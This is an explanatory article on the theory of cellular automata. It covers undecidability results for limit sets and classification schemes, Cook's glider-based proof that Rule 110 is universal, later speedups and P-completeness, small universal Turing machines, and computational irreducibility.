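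Wolfram conjectured that the limit sets of rules in his first two classes are regular. He expected most rules in the other two classes to produce more complicated languages, context-sensitive for chaotic class 3 rules and unrestricted for class 4 rules, at least when the starting patterns are finite. He reasoned that finite patterns in class 3 usually grow at a steady rate, so a machine can check whether a given pattern of n cells ever appears by following each candidate start only until it grows larger than n cells. Patterns in class 4 can grow very large and shrink again, so the machine cannot safely stop at any particular size.

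Wolfram also expected many questions about class 3 and 4 limit sets to be undecidable, including whether a given block ever disappears permanently. He speculated that undecidability is common in physics.

### What Hurd and Kari proved

Hurd confirmed much of this account for limit sets in general, though not the proposed match between classes and languages. Hurd proved in *Formal Language Characterization of Cellular Automaton Limit Sets* that no procedure can always determine whether a given string occurs in a given rule's limit set. Hurd's *Recursive Cellular Automata Invariant Sets* gave examples of limit sets that are regular, context-free and context-sensitive.

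To test whether a string of length m is in the limit set, a program can compute what every block of length m + 2rt becomes after t steps, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the string is not in the set, it will be missing from the results at some finite t, and the search ends. If the string is in the set, the search may continue forever. A program can therefore list all the excluded strings, as Hurd showed, but there may be no way to list the permitted ones. Wolfram's paper reverses the two and describes the permitted strings as the ones that can always be listed.

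Hurd proved that, for some rules, no algorithm can list all the permitted strings. The proof uses a rule that simulates a Turing machine between two walls. The space between the walls contains the input for some program, followed by m spare cells. The machine checks whether the program runs for m steps without halting. If it does, the machine moves the right-hand wall in by one cell and starts again.

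The block with the machine in its starting state and no spare cells left can appear very late only if there were many spare cells at the beginning, which requires the program to have run for at least as many steps as there were spare cells. The block is therefore in the limit set exactly when the program never halts. No procedure can list all the inputs on which a universal machine runs forever, so a limit set can be more complicated than an unrestricted language.

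Jarkko Kari proved a much more general result, which Guillon and Richard (2010) describe in *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata*. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. Kari proved the same for properties of limit sets. For example, no procedure can decide for every rule whether its limit set is regular, or whether it contains only one configuration.

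In outline, the proof starts with a rule N and asks whether N drives every starting row to the same uniform row. Mathematicians already knew this to be undecidable. Take two more rules, one whose limit set has the property in question and one whose limit set lacks it, and combine each of them with N. The combined rule has extra cells that do three jobs at once:

- they store a frozen row for the original rule to work on;
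- they run N, and vanish if N dies out;
- they run a "firing squad", a scheme for making all cells enter a special state at the same moment, which releases the frozen row.

If N always dies out, the extra cells vanish within a fixed time and leave the original two limit sets, only one of which has the property. If N can survive forever, the firing squad can release any frozen row arbitrarily late, and both combinations have the same limit set. Testing both combinations for the property would therefore show whether N always dies out, because the results would differ only in the first case.

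Guillon and Richard extended the theorem to rules with only two cell states. When the number of cell states is fixed, the only exception in one dimension is the question of whether the limit set contains every configuration. Applying Wolfram's construction to a single step of the rule settles this question, because the rule can produce every row exactly when each state of the resulting machine has an arrow for every symbol.

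Leaving extremely rare rows, like those Rule 128 illustrates, out of the limit set does not restore decidability. Delacourt (2021), in *Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata*, proved a similar theorem for a version of the limit set that is meant to exclude atypical behaviour.

These theorems all concern methods that would work for every rule. One can still work out the limit sets of particular rules, as Wolfram did for Rules 76 and 128.

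### The four classes are undecidable

Wolfram's classes had only informal definitions, so nobody could prove much about them as they stood. Culik and Yu (1988), in *Undecidability of CA Classification Schemes*, replaced them with exact ones, which apply to starting rows with finitely many cells outside a resting state such as 0:

1. Every such row eventually settles into the uniform resting state.
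2. Every such row eventually begins to repeat.
3. A procedure exists to determine whether one given row will ever turn into another.
4. All rules belong to this class.

Each class contains the one before it. Culik and Yu proved that no procedure can determine which classes an arbitrary rule belongs to.

Sutner (1989) showed in *A Note on Culik-Yu Classes* that deciding whether a rule belongs to the first or second class is exactly as hard as deciding whether a Turing machine halts on every input. Even a device that could solve the ordinary halting problem, which concerns a single input, could not decide this. Membership in the third class is harder still to decide.

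For the first class, Sutner's proof uses a rule that simulates a Turing machine and erases everything if the machine halts. The rule belongs to the class exactly when the machine halts from every configuration. But a cellular automaton can start in the middle of a computation that no real input would lead to, and the machine might then run forever even if it halts on every real input. To prevent this, Sutner added a tag with an input and a step count. Before each simulated step, the machine reruns the computation from that input and halts if the result does not match the tape.

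These results are about Culik and Yu's definitions, which differ from Wolfram's. Wolfram proposed several schemes, one of which sorted rules by how finite patterns grow: they disappear, reach a fixed size, expand at a steady rate, or grow and shrink irregularly. *On the classifiability of Cellular Automata* describes patterns that grow only as fast as log t and argues that one of Wolfram's schemes fails. It accepts that Culik and Yu's scheme divides all automata into four classes.

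### Complexity is not universality

Wolfram's theory measures how hard it is to describe the set of patterns a rule can produce from all possible starting patterns. Universality instead depends on whether a starting pattern can be chosen to make the rule carry out any given computation. Wolfram noted that a universal rule would lead to undecidable questions about its long-run behaviour, but that such questions can also arise for rules that are not universal.

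A large machine is weak evidence of a rule's computing power. Rule 94 needs machines with 15, 230 and 3,904 states after the first three steps, yet almost every starting row settles into repetition. The growth comes from special starting rows in which the cells form pairs of equal states. These rows produce chaos, but they occur with vanishingly small probability. A rule can also need a large machine without excluding many patterns. One two-state rule of radius 2 needs a machine with the maximum of 65,535 states after a single step, although the shortest block it excludes is 36 cells long.

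A universal cellular automaton can have a simple limit set. Some early researchers assumed otherwise, but Guillon, Meunier and Theyssier (2010), in *Clandestine Simulations in Cellular Automata*, cite a Turing-universal counterexample from 1993. They also build an automaton with a simple limit set that is intrinsically universal, meaning it can simulate every other one-dimensional cellular automaton.

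Their method again uses frozen rows and a firing squad. They start with any universal rule and add cells that can release an arbitrary row at an arbitrarily late time. Every row of the original rule's cells then belongs to the limit set, which hides any complicated structure the rule had before. The original rule still works on its own cells, so the new automaton is also universal.

The figures would not have revealed that Rule 110 is universal either. After three steps, Rule 110 needs only 160 states, while Rule 104 needs 2,340 and Rule 22 needs 4,506.

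## Rule 110: Cook's proof of universality

Rule 110 has no special states for wires or for the head of a Turing machine, so anyone computing with it must build the parts from patterns the rule already produces. Wolfram considers this economical because one simple rule can supply many kinds of parts, but it is usually hard to see how the patterns could fit together.

Cook made the proof easier by having Rule 110 simulate cyclic tag systems, which are simpler than Turing machines. Tag systems can simulate any Turing machine, cyclic tag systems can simulate any tag system, and Rule 110 can simulate a large enough class of cyclic tag systems to be universal.

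### From a Turing machine to a tag system

A tag system, invented by the logician Emil Post, edits a string of symbols. Each symbol is assigned a string, which may be empty. At each step, the system reads the first symbol, deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front and appends the string assigned to the symbol it read. A 2-tag system deletes two symbols per step but reads only the first. It halts when fewer than two symbols remain.

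Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, mentions a small example by Liesbeth De Mol, with the rules A → CY, C → A and Y → AAA. Here it starts with four As and then with three:

```
AAAA → AACY → CYCY → CYA → AA
AAA  → ACY  → YCY  → YAAA → AAAAA
```

A string of n As becomes n/2 As if n is even and (3n + 1)/2 As if n is odd. When n is even, the system reads the Cs and skips the Ys, but an odd n puts it one symbol out of step, so it reads the Ys instead. The system can therefore halve a number and act differently depending on the remainder.

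John Cocke and Marvin Minsky used this in 1964 to simulate Turing machines with 2-tag systems. Suppose the tape contains only 0s and 1s. The part to the left of the head is a binary number whose last digit is next to the head, and the part to the right is another such number, read in the opposite direction. If the machine writes the bit w and moves right, then:

- the left number doubles and increases by w;
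- the right number halves, rounded down;
- the remainder from the halving is the new symbol under the head.

For a move to the left, the two numbers swap roles. The tag system stores a number n as n copies of a letter. In the example below, the left number is 1, the right number is 3, and the machine writes a 1 and moves right. H marks the start and M the middle, each L adds one to the left number and each R adds one to the right, and x is a filler that the system deletes without reading. The letters also record the machine's internal state and the symbol under its head, but the example omits these.

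```
start          H x L x M x R x R x R x
after round 1  h x l x l x l x m r r r
after round 2  h1 h0 l1 l0 l1 l0 l1 l0 m1 m0 r1 r0
after round 3  H x L x L x L x M x R x
```

In round 1, L produces lxlx, which doubles the left number, and H adds one more l because the machine writes a 1. The right-hand letters lose their fillers, so in round 2 the system reads only every second one, which halves their number. The m and the three r's are four symbols, which the system deletes in two steps, and round 3 begins with h1. The system then reads only the letters marked 1 and replaces them with the letters for a machine that has a 1 under its head.

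If the right number were 2, there would be only three symbols from m onwards. The last deletion would take h1 as well, so round 3 would begin with h0 and read only the letters marked 0. These produce the letters for a machine with a 0 under its head. (The string for h0 starts with an extra x, which the final deletion of the round removes.)

Other versions delete more symbols at a time. For example, *Rule 110* (Richard, 2008) uses a tag system that deletes four symbols per step and also simulates each step of the Turing machine in three rounds. Storing numbers this way makes the strings very long, but later researchers solved this problem with a different encoding.

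### From a tag system to a cyclic tag system

A tag system may have hundreds of symbols, and a direct simulation would need a separate reaction for each. Cook invented cyclic tag systems to avoid this. A cyclic tag system has a word of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of strings, which it cycles through in order. At each step, the system deletes the first bit of the word and takes the next string on the list. It appends that string to the word if the deleted bit was 1 and skips it if the bit was 0.

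With the list 010, 000, 1111 and the starting word 11001, the first five steps are:

| Word | Next string | First bit | New word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11001 | 010 | 1 | 1001010 |
| 1001010 | 000 | 1 | 001010000 |
| 001010000 | 1111 | 0 | 01010000 |
| 01010000 | 010 | 0 | 1010000 |
| 1010000 | 000 | 1 | 010000000 |

A cyclic tag system can simulate a 2-tag system with n symbols by encoding symbol i as n bits with a single 1 in place i. Its list has 2n strings. The first n encode the strings that the 2-tag system appends for each symbol, in order, and the last n are empty.

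In the encoding of De Mol's tag system, A is 100, C is 010 and Y is 001. The cyclic tag system's list is 010001, 100, 100100100 and then three empty strings. The word AAA becomes 100100100. Its first bit is 1, so the cyclic tag system appends 010001, the code for CY. The next two bits are 0 and add nothing. The next three bits are the second A, and its 1 appends an empty string. After six steps, the word is 100010001, the code for ACY, which is what the tag system produces from AAA in one step.

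This works for any symbol because the 1 in place i reaches the front when string i is next. The 1 in the second symbol adds nothing because the remaining n strings in the list are empty. After 2n steps, the system has carried out one step of the tag system and the list is back at the beginning. For a tag system that deletes s symbols per step, the list needs sn strings, all empty except the first n.

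Cyclic tag systems suit gliders well. The only decision at each step is whether to append the next string to the far end of the word, and nothing has to travel back and forth along a tape.

### The background and the gliders

From a random starting row, Rule 110 soon fills much of the grid with a repeating background, which Cook named the ether. One full period of it is 14 cells long. Here is the background at two successive steps:

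```
step 0    11111000100110
step 1    10001001101111
```

The second row is the first shifted four cells to the left, wrapping around at the edge. After seven steps the background has shifted 28 cells, or two periods, so it looks the same as at the start.

Gliders are disturbances in this background. The simplest, the A glider, consists of six extra cells. The brackets below mark it at steps 0 and 3:

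```
step 0    11111000100110[111110]11111000100110
step 1    10001001101111 100011 10001001101111
step 2    10011011111000 100110 10011011111000
step 3    1011111000100110[111110]111110001001
```

After three steps, the glider returns to its original form two cells to the right. The background on either side has shifted 12 cells to the left, which is equivalent to two cells to the right because its pattern repeats every 14 cells.

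Martínez, Adamatzky and McIntosh (2016), in *A Computation in a Cellular Automaton Collider Rule 110*, list 14 kinds of glider and a glider gun:

| Pattern | Movement in one cycle | Cells per step |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 right in 3 steps | 0.67 |
| D₁, D₂ | 2 right in 10 steps | 0.20 |
| C₁, C₂, C₃ | none in 7 steps | 0 |
| F | 4 left in 36 steps | 0.11 |
| H | 18 left in 92 steps | 0.20 |
| Glider gun | 20 left in 77 steps | 0.26 |
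| E | 4 left in 15 steps | 0.27 |
| Ē | 8 left in 30 steps | 0.27 |
| G | 14 left in 42 steps | 0.33 |
| B | 2 left in 4 steps | 0.50 |
| B̄, B̂ | 6 left in 12 steps | 0.50 |

The C patterns stay in place, although the catalogue counts them as gliders. Gliders can move at most two-thirds of a cell per step to the right or half a cell per step to the left. Some kinds can be made wider without limit, and groups of A gliders can travel packed together.

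### The parts of the machine

Cook needed only a few of these gliders. C₂ stays in place and can store the word, Ē brings data from the right, and A comes from the left. All the parts are groups of gliders:

| Part | Gliders | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape data | 4 C₂ per bit | stationary | holds the current word |
| Table data | 12 Ē per bit | left | brings in the strings on the list |
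| Leader | several E and Ē | left | precedes each string and reads one bit of the word |
| Moving data | 4 Ē per bit | left | carries an admitted string to the end of the word |
| Ossifier | 4 A packed together | right | turns one moving Ē into a stationary C₂ |

The starting row has the word in the middle, with its first bit on the right. To the right of the word, the whole list of strings repeats forever. To the left, there is an endless supply of ossifiers in sets of four. For the word 10, the layout is:

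```
ossifiers →      0 1      ← leader, string 1, leader, string 2, ...
```

The spacing between gliders determines whether a group stands for 0 or 1. In the tape data, the gaps between the four C₂s are 9, 9 and 7 for a 1, and 9, 5 and 7 for a 0. These gaps are counted in the small triangles that the background forms when successive rows are drawn below one another. In the moving data, the gaps are 27, 21 and 27 for a 1, and 27, 27 and 27 for a 0.

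### One bit from start to finish

In the layout above, the leader reaches the 1 first. The collision destroys both and leaves a pair of Ē gliders and a pattern that Cook calls an acceptor. The pair moves left and passes through everything in its way without affecting the computation. The acceptor remains in the path of string 1.

The acceptor converts the string as it arrives, through a repeating sequence of collisions that Martínez, McIntosh and colleagues describe in *Reproducing the cyclic tag system developed by Matthew Cook with Rule 110*. One Ē turns a C₁ into a pair of C₃s, and two more Ēs turn the pair back into a C₁. Each round of three Ēs also sends one new Ē to the left, so the 12 gliders of a table bit become the four gliders of a moving bit.

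When the acceptor meets the next leader, it disappears and changes the leader into a form that can read a bit. Cook calls a leader "raw" before this change. The next bit of the word, here the 0, is now at the right-hand end, ready for the leader to read.

Meanwhile, the moving data passes through the 0. Each Ē and C₂ survives the collision intact, and the spacing within each group stays the same. On the other side, the moving data meets a set of ossifiers. Each ossifier and Ē destroy each other and leave a C₂, so four collisions produce one new bit of tape data. The ossifiers are the same for both bits, and the spacing of the Ēs determines whether the new bit is a 0 or a 1.

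The first bit of string 1 arrives first and becomes fixed to the left of the old word. The second bit passes through the first and becomes fixed further left, and so on. The word runs from right to left, so the new bits end up in the right order.

Next, the prepared leader hits the 0, and the collision produces a rejector instead of an acceptor. The rejector destroys the gliders of string 2 one after another until it reaches the following leader, which it prepares as the acceptor did. The machine has deleted the 0 and appended nothing, as the cyclic tag system requires.

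If the simulated Turing machine halts, the tag system reads a symbol whose string is empty and stops producing new data. An ossifier then collides with the tape data, which creates an F glider. Cook arranged the construction so that an F glider appears in no other case. When the glider first appears, it brings the 14-cell pattern 01101001101000 into the row, and this pattern signals halting.

### Spacing and timing

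These collisions work only if the gliders meet in the right alignment. Life's gliders also need accurate timing, but they travel through empty space, whereas every part of a Rule 110 construction has to fit into a constantly changing background.

The same two gliders can react in several ways, depending on their alignment. An Ē glider repeats its cycle every 30 steps, so its collision with a C₂ depends only on a certain distance modulo 4 (the remainder after dividing by 4). Its collision with an ossifier depends on a different distance modulo 6. In one of the six alignments, the Ē passes through the ossifier. In three others, the collision leaves a C₂, but the construction can use only one of these. The second leaves the C₂ in the wrong position, and the third would prevent some gliders from passing through the ossifiers as they should.

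Fixing one alignment can spoil another. The leader must read the tape data correctly, the gliders it leaves behind must pass through every ossifier, and the moving data must cross the tape data but not the ossifiers. How the table data is converted also affects the position of the next leader, so the first bit of each string needs slightly different spacing from the later bits.

Cook proves by induction that the alignments stay correct. The earlier collisions around the region of background between two gliders determine how far apart they are. There are only a few kinds of region, so one can check that each leads to the right collision. Crossings preserve the distances that matter because they shift parallel gliders by the same amount.

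He also gives a way to assemble the starting row from ready-made blocks. Each block has a zigzag edge that fits the next one. Most blocks go through a cycle of 30 rows. A program stores those rows and selects the one that continues the row so far, so it need not calculate the alignment of distant gliders.

The ossifiers need enough space between sets as well. If a set arrives before there is new moving data for it, an ossifier will hit the tape data and give a false halting signal. Cook's formula for the gap, as Cotler and colleagues state it, is:

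v = 76 × (number of 1s in the list) + 80 × (number of 0s) + 60 × (number of non-empty strings) + 43 × (number of empty strings)

Here v is the number of background blocks between one set of four ossifiers and the next. For the list 111111, empty, 000000, empty, v is 456 + 480 + 120 + 86 = 1,142.

The construction requires every pass through the list to append at least one non-empty string, because no fixed gap would be enough if the machine could skip strings indefinitely. A list derived from a tag system meets this condition until the machine halts, provided that the tag system assigns a non-empty string to every symbol it reads.

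### Why string lengths are multiples of six

An erased string still affects what comes after it. Each bit of table data has two components, so a string of c bits has 2c components with 2c − 1 gaps between them. As the rejector destroys the components, each gap changes the position from which the rejector prepares the next leader.

Two distances have to come out right. The first determines whether the pair of Ēs from the next reading will pass through the ossifiers. Adding up the contributions gives

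4 + 1 + 5(2c − 1) + 2 = 10c + 2.

The required value is 2 modulo 6, so 10c must be a multiple of 6, which requires c to be a multiple of 3.

The second distance determines whether the leader will read the next bit correctly:

1 + 0 + 3 + 3(2c − 1) = 6c + 1.

Here the required value is 1 modulo 4, so 6c must be a multiple of 4, and c must therefore be even. Both conditions hold exactly when c is a multiple of 6. An admitted string causes no such problem, and Cook notes that a string can have any length if the system will always append it. Empty strings need a special short leader.

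One can give every string a suitable length by writing five extra 0s after each bit of the starting word and of every string on the list, and putting five empty strings after each original string. The extra 0s then line up only with the extra empty strings and change nothing. The new system does the same computation in six times as many steps. With a tag system, one can instead add unused symbols until the size of its alphabet is a multiple of 6. Each symbol's code, and every string made from these codes, then has a suitable length.

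The original design of February 1994 failed at this point because it used a different one of the three collisions that turn an Ē into a C₂. According to Cook, the equation for passing through the ossifiers then had an odd number on one side and an even number on the other, whatever the value of c, so no choice of string lengths could satisfy it. He found the mistake and corrected it within weeks by changing the collision.

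### From conjecture to publication

Wolfram describes on Wolfram Science how the proof came about. He had suspected since 1985 that Rule 110 was universal, and decided to settle the question when he began his book *A New Kind of Science* in 1991. He gave the task to Cook, then a young assistant. The first results were encouraging, but after a few months Cook began to doubt that a proof was possible. Wolfram insisted that he continue. Cook developed software for designing arrangements of gliders, and found the main elements of the proof in 1994.

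Cook presented the result at a conference at the Santa Fe Institute in 1998, and it was originally meant to appear in a volume called *New Constructions in Cellular Automata*. Esolang's *Rule 110* lists the legal dispute that followed as *Wolfram Research Inc. v. Cook*, filed in 2000 in a federal court in California. A commenter quoted in the forum post *Wolfram Research v Cook* writes that Wolfram obtained a court order to stop Cook from presenting the result before the book came out, on the grounds that publication would break a non-disclosure agreement. Another commenter there notes that, by Wolfram's account, Cook had not discovered the result independently, because he had been assigned to prove Rule 110 universal.

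Wolfram outlined the construction in his 2002 book. Cook published the proof in the journal *Complex Systems* in 2004, and wrote there that he had developed this proof of Wolfram's conjecture while assisting Wolfram.

Wolfram writes in his book that some mistakes in the proof were corrected in 1998. Cook disagrees. He says that the basic construction was complete in 1994 but left many of the spacings open, and that in 1998 he chose a compact set of spacings for a program that generates starting rows. He settled on a standard method of measuring the distances in 1999, while writing the paper.

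### Reconstructions and corrections

Martínez and colleagues could not at first rebuild the machine from Wolfram's book. The book omitted the special spacing for the first bit of each string, and one of its pictures showed the wrong group of gliders for a moving 1. Cook cleared up these problems in correspondence in November 2002. By February 2003 they had a working version, which ran for 57,400 steps on a row of 56,240 cells and wrote the bits 1110111. They described every part as an exact string of 0s and 1s so others could reproduce the machine without special software.

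Richard rebuilt the proof more abstractly. He draws a computation as a map in which lines stand for gliders, or for groups of gliders travelling together, and points stand for collisions. The map uses 18 kinds of line and 23 kinds of point. He had proved with Nicolas Ollinger that, for any such finite map, an algorithm can find all the spacings for which the map describes a real run of the automaton. This result replaces much of the detailed measurement in Cook's argument. The multiple-of-6 condition appears here too, because each erased bit causes a small shift that the next parts cannot correct until six shifts have added up.

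Cotler and colleagues found a further problem when they simulated the construction. Cook's 2009 instructions use the same short leader for every empty string, but two of these leaders in a row did not behave correctly. This matters because a list from a tag system normally ends with many empty strings in a row. They solved the problem by adding a second kind of short leader for an empty string that follows another.

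They also specified when and how to read the current word from the grid, which Cook had not done. In their version, the automaton runs until the next leader is close to the first remaining bit. At that moment, every bit of the word is either tape data or moving data, and a simple program can translate both. Their software lets users run the construction with cyclic tag systems of their own.

### Has a computer checked the proof?

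Wolfram and Cook suggested that a computer should eventually be able to check the whole proof. Simulations are a useful test, but each covers only one starting row for a finite number of steps. A proof checker could establish that the construction works for every suitable cyclic tag system and any number of steps.

There seems to be no complete check of this kind yet. The Wolfram Cloud notebook *Cocke-Minsky Universality Chain* fully proves the middle link in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It shows that one step of a 2-tag system with n symbols corresponds to exactly 2n steps of the cyclic tag system. However, it assumes without proof that tag systems can simulate Turing machines, and it does not cover Rule 110, because its final goal is a result about a small Turing machine.

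A Lean library by Spivack addresses Rule 110 more directly. It verifies the background's 14-cell period and the C gliders, but it assumes as an axiom that Rule 110 can simulate any computation.

The library also contains an argument for universality that does not use Cook's construction, but that argument is incomplete. When the middle cell is 1, Rule 110 outputs the NAND of the cell's two neighbours, which is 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit, but a circuit also needs a way to carry signals between gates. Rule 76 has the same four table entries and never changes a row after the first step, so these entries alone do not make a rule universal.

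## What Rule 110's universality costs and implies

Cook's original chain of simulations makes Rule 110 exponentially slower than the Turing machine it simulates. The slowdown comes from the tag system, which stores the machine's tape as numbers in unary, with one letter for each unit. Fifty binary digits can require about 10¹⁵ letters, and the tag system has to read through all of them to simulate one step of the Turing machine.

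Cook later explained why an encoding shorter than unary was hard to find. The value of a binary digit depends on its place, but a tag system can hardly detect which letters are next to each other. The only information it keeps while reading is whether it is aligned with the pairs of letters, and it cannot change this alignment separately for each letter. Unary works because a count of letters doesn't depend on their order.

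### How Neary and Woods made it fast

In *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, Neary and Woods (2006) replaced the tag system with a clockwise Turing machine. Its tape is a loop, and its head moves only clockwise. At each step, it can replace the symbol under the head with one symbol or two, and writing two lengthens the loop. It simulates an ordinary Turing machine's move to the right with a single clockwise step. To simulate a move to the left, the head goes all the way round the loop and shifts every symbol one cell clockwise, so it ends up over the symbol that used to be on its left.

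A cyclic tag system can imitate this loop, because bits leave its word at the front and new ones join at the end. The hard part is to make the symbol under the head react to the machine's internal state while all the others stay the same. Neary and Woods isolate that symbol by repeatedly crossing out every second one. A counter, which starts at a power of two no smaller than the number of symbols, halves at the same time. Here the head is on the first of five symbols:

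```
           symbols left    counter
start      1 0 1 1 0       8
round 1    1 . 1 . 0       4
round 2    1 . . . 0       2
round 3    1 . . . .       1
```

The system uses its list of strings to find every second item. During a halving pass, the code for each item is exactly half as long as the list, so items alternately meet the first and second halves, only one of which contains crossed-out replacements. An odd number of items leaves the system halfway through the list, which shows when the counter has reached 1. The code for the internal state then moves the list to a position that only that state uses. There, the isolated symbol selects the string that carries out the machine's instruction, and the crossed-out symbols return to normal.

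If the Turing machine runs for t steps, its tape has at most about t symbols. One pass takes time proportional to t, and isolating a symbol takes about log t rounds. The clockwise machine may need t² steps because of its trips round the loop, so the total time is proportional to t³ log t. Neary (2008), in *Small universal Turing machines*, eliminated the clockwise machine and reduced the total to t² log t. For t = 1,000, t² log t is about ten million, ignoring constant factors, while 2ᵗ has 302 digits.

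The same method works for ordinary tag systems. Many of the smallest universal Turing machines simulate tag systems, so they also turned out to be exponentially faster than anyone had shown. Until then, it had seemed plausible that a very small universal machine had to be very slow.

### Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete

The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n. The class NC contains the problems in P that a polynomial number of processors working in parallel can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of log n. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it by a program that uses very little memory. If any P-complete problem were in NC, all of P would be. Most computer scientists believe that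 P and NC are different, but no one has proved it.

Neary and Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. The problem is to decide whether a given cell will be in state 1 after t steps from a given starting row. The input contains t in unary, so simulating t steps takes time polynomial in the length of the input.

The problem is in P because only the 2t + 1 cells in the light cone matter, and a program can update them step by step. For the other half of the proof, a simple program can translate any problem in P, given as a Turing machine that solves it and the machine's input, into a starting row for Rule 110. The row needs the repeating patterns on both sides, but the number of copies only has to grow in proportion to the number of steps the cyclic tag system takes. Earlier proofs for one-dimensional automata with radius 1 needed six states, and later four.

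Rule 90 has a large parallel shortcut. After 2ᵏ steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 2ᵏ places away from it was 1 at the start. A computer can therefore cover 1,000 steps in six jumps, of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps, updating all the cells in parallel each time. No comparable shortcut works for every starting row of Rule 110 unless P = NC. Under similar assumptions, this also limits what transformers can compute, because they have a fixed number of parallel layers.

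The theorem still does not rule out smaller savings. One processor per cell can predict t steps in time t, and a method that took only √t time would not contradict the theorem. P-completeness also does not exclude large shortcuts for particular starting rows.

### Do the repeating patterns do the computing?

The repeating patterns on both sides of Cook's starting row do not depend on the input, so they cannot contain the answer. But they do provide structures that the automaton would otherwise have to generate during the computation.

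Cotler and colleagues turn this into a precise condition. Their encoder may write only a finite region in the middle of the grid. The rest of the grid must be filled with a background from a fixed, finite list, each made of finitely many regions with a repeating pattern. This excludes the shift automaton with the machine's whole future written along its row. The automaton that only counts steps fails because its row of 1s can outgrow the region the decoder may read.

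Rule 110 passes this test. Cotler and colleagues proved that its encoder and decoder need only polynomial time, and that the simulation slows the machine down only polynomially. Cook also describes a variant for cyclic tag systems that may skip any number of strings in a row. In this variant, the gaps between ossifiers grow steadily towards the left, so the pattern never repeats and the definition does not cover it.

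Much less is known about finite patterns on a background of 0s. Neary reports an observation by Sutner that an algorithm can determine whether one such pattern ever turns into another. Under the rule table, the leftmost 1 always produces a new 1 on its left and the rightmost 1 stays where it is, so the pattern grows by exactly one cell per step. A pattern of 10 cells can therefore become a given pattern of 25 cells only at step 15, and simulating 15 steps shows whether it does. This does not prove that Rule 110 needs repeating backgrounds to be universal, because a computation could signal its result with a small pattern somewhere inside the growing row, and the algorithm does not determine whether such a pattern will ever appear.

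Intrinsic universality, the ability to simulate every other cellular automaton of the same dimension, is a stricter requirement. The encoder must translate an infinite row block by block, in the same way everywhere. For example, Rule 76 can simulate Rule 4, which keeps a 1 only if both its neighbours are 0. The encoder writes every cell twice. An isolated 1 becomes 11, which Rule 76 leaves alone. Two adjacent 1s become 1111, which Rule 76 turns into 1001. The decoder reads only the pair 11 as a 1, so both 1s have disappeared, as Rule 4 requires.

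Cotler and colleagues proved that any intrinsically universal automaton can support self-replicating patterns that also compute, but that some Turing-universal automata cannot. They conjecture that Rule 110 can. Neary notes that proving Rule 110 intrinsically universal would show that it can simulate Turing machines in linear time.

### Very small Turing machines

A Turing machine that simulates Rule 110 is also weakly universal, and it can be very small because the rule is so simple. Cook, David Eppstein and Wolfram found four such machines, and Neary and Woods found three smaller ones in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007). The table compares the number of states each design needs with the number needed by Neary's smallest known machines of 2008 for an ordinary blank tape.

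| Symbols | Blank tape | Cook, Eppstein and Wolfram | Neary and Woods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | – |

The complete program for the machine with three states and three symbols has only eight instructions. Each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state:

| Symbol read | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
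| 0 | 1, left, 1 | 0, right, 1 | b, left, 1 |
| 1 | b, left, 2 | 1, left, 2 | 0, right, 3 |
| b | b, left, 3 | not used | 1, right, 3 |

The head sweeps left to compute the next row of Rule 110, then right to restore the original notation. For example, on the way left it changes the cells 0001 to 11bb, where 1 stands for 0 and b stands for 1. On the way back it changes them to 0011, the next row.

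The machine needs fewer states because it guesses some of the cells' new values. For six of the eight neighbourhoods, the middle cell and its right neighbour are enough to determine the middle cell's new value. If both are 1, the machine treats the left neighbour as 1 and writes the symbol for 0. If the left neighbour turns out to be 0, the machine goes back and corrects the symbol.

Markers in the repeating words make the head reverse direction. Each marker works only once, so the sweeps get longer. The head reaches distant copies of the words later, so those copies must show Rule 110's background at later steps. The longer sweeps raise the total time to t⁴ log² t, which is still polynomial. These machines never halt, but an observer can watch for the encoded form of Cook's halting glider.

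### Other elementary rules

Three other elementary rules are universal because they are equivalent to Rule 110, as *On the Dynamic Qualitative Behaviour of Universal Computation* (2012) notes. Swapping left and right gives Rule 124, swapping 0s and 1s gives Rule 137, and doing both gives Rule 193. Rule 54 is the leading candidate for universality among the remaining rules. *Wolfram's Classification and Computation in Cellular Automata Classes III and IV* (2012) cites a measure of how well rules transfer information as supporting evidence, but there still seems to be no proof.

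*A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, October 2026) showed that three trivial rules, each of which alone soon produces only fixed or repeating patterns, can together reproduce Rule 110 exactly. The cells follow Rules 36, 37 and 5 in turn along the row. Each block of three cells represents one cell of Rule 110, with 100 for 0 and 000 for 1, and three steps of the mixed automaton equal one step of Rule 110. For example, if every block starts as 000, the blocks become 011, then 100, then 100. This changes every 1 to a 0, as Rule 110 requires for the neighbourhood 111.

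Rule 110 distinguishes left from right, although none of the three rules does. This asymmetry comes from the order of the rules, which is why two alternating rules would not be enough. On rings of at least 256 cells, between 91% and 100% of random starting rows settled into imitating Rule 110. The mixture does not add to the list of universal elementary rules, because an elementary automaton applies the same rule to every cell. Noronha also suggests that a single mirror-symmetric rule cannot produce such complex behaviour. Rule 54 is mirror-symmetric, so a proof that it is universal would refute this suggestion.

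### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome substantially faster than running it. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) formalizes this as the requirement that, for almost all starting states, any algorithm that predicts the state after t steps takes time at least proportional to t. The requirement covers "almost all" starting states because some are always easy to predict. For example, a row of 0s never changes under Rule 110.

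A question about a system's behaviour can be undecidable even if the system is not irreducible from any starting state, although the same paper argues otherwise. For example, a universal automaton could simulate a Turing machine but count for 2ᵏ steps after the machine's k-th step. Its long-run behaviour would still be undecidable, but after t steps it would have simulated only about log t steps of the machine. A program could therefore predict its state by simulating those steps and working out where the counter stands.

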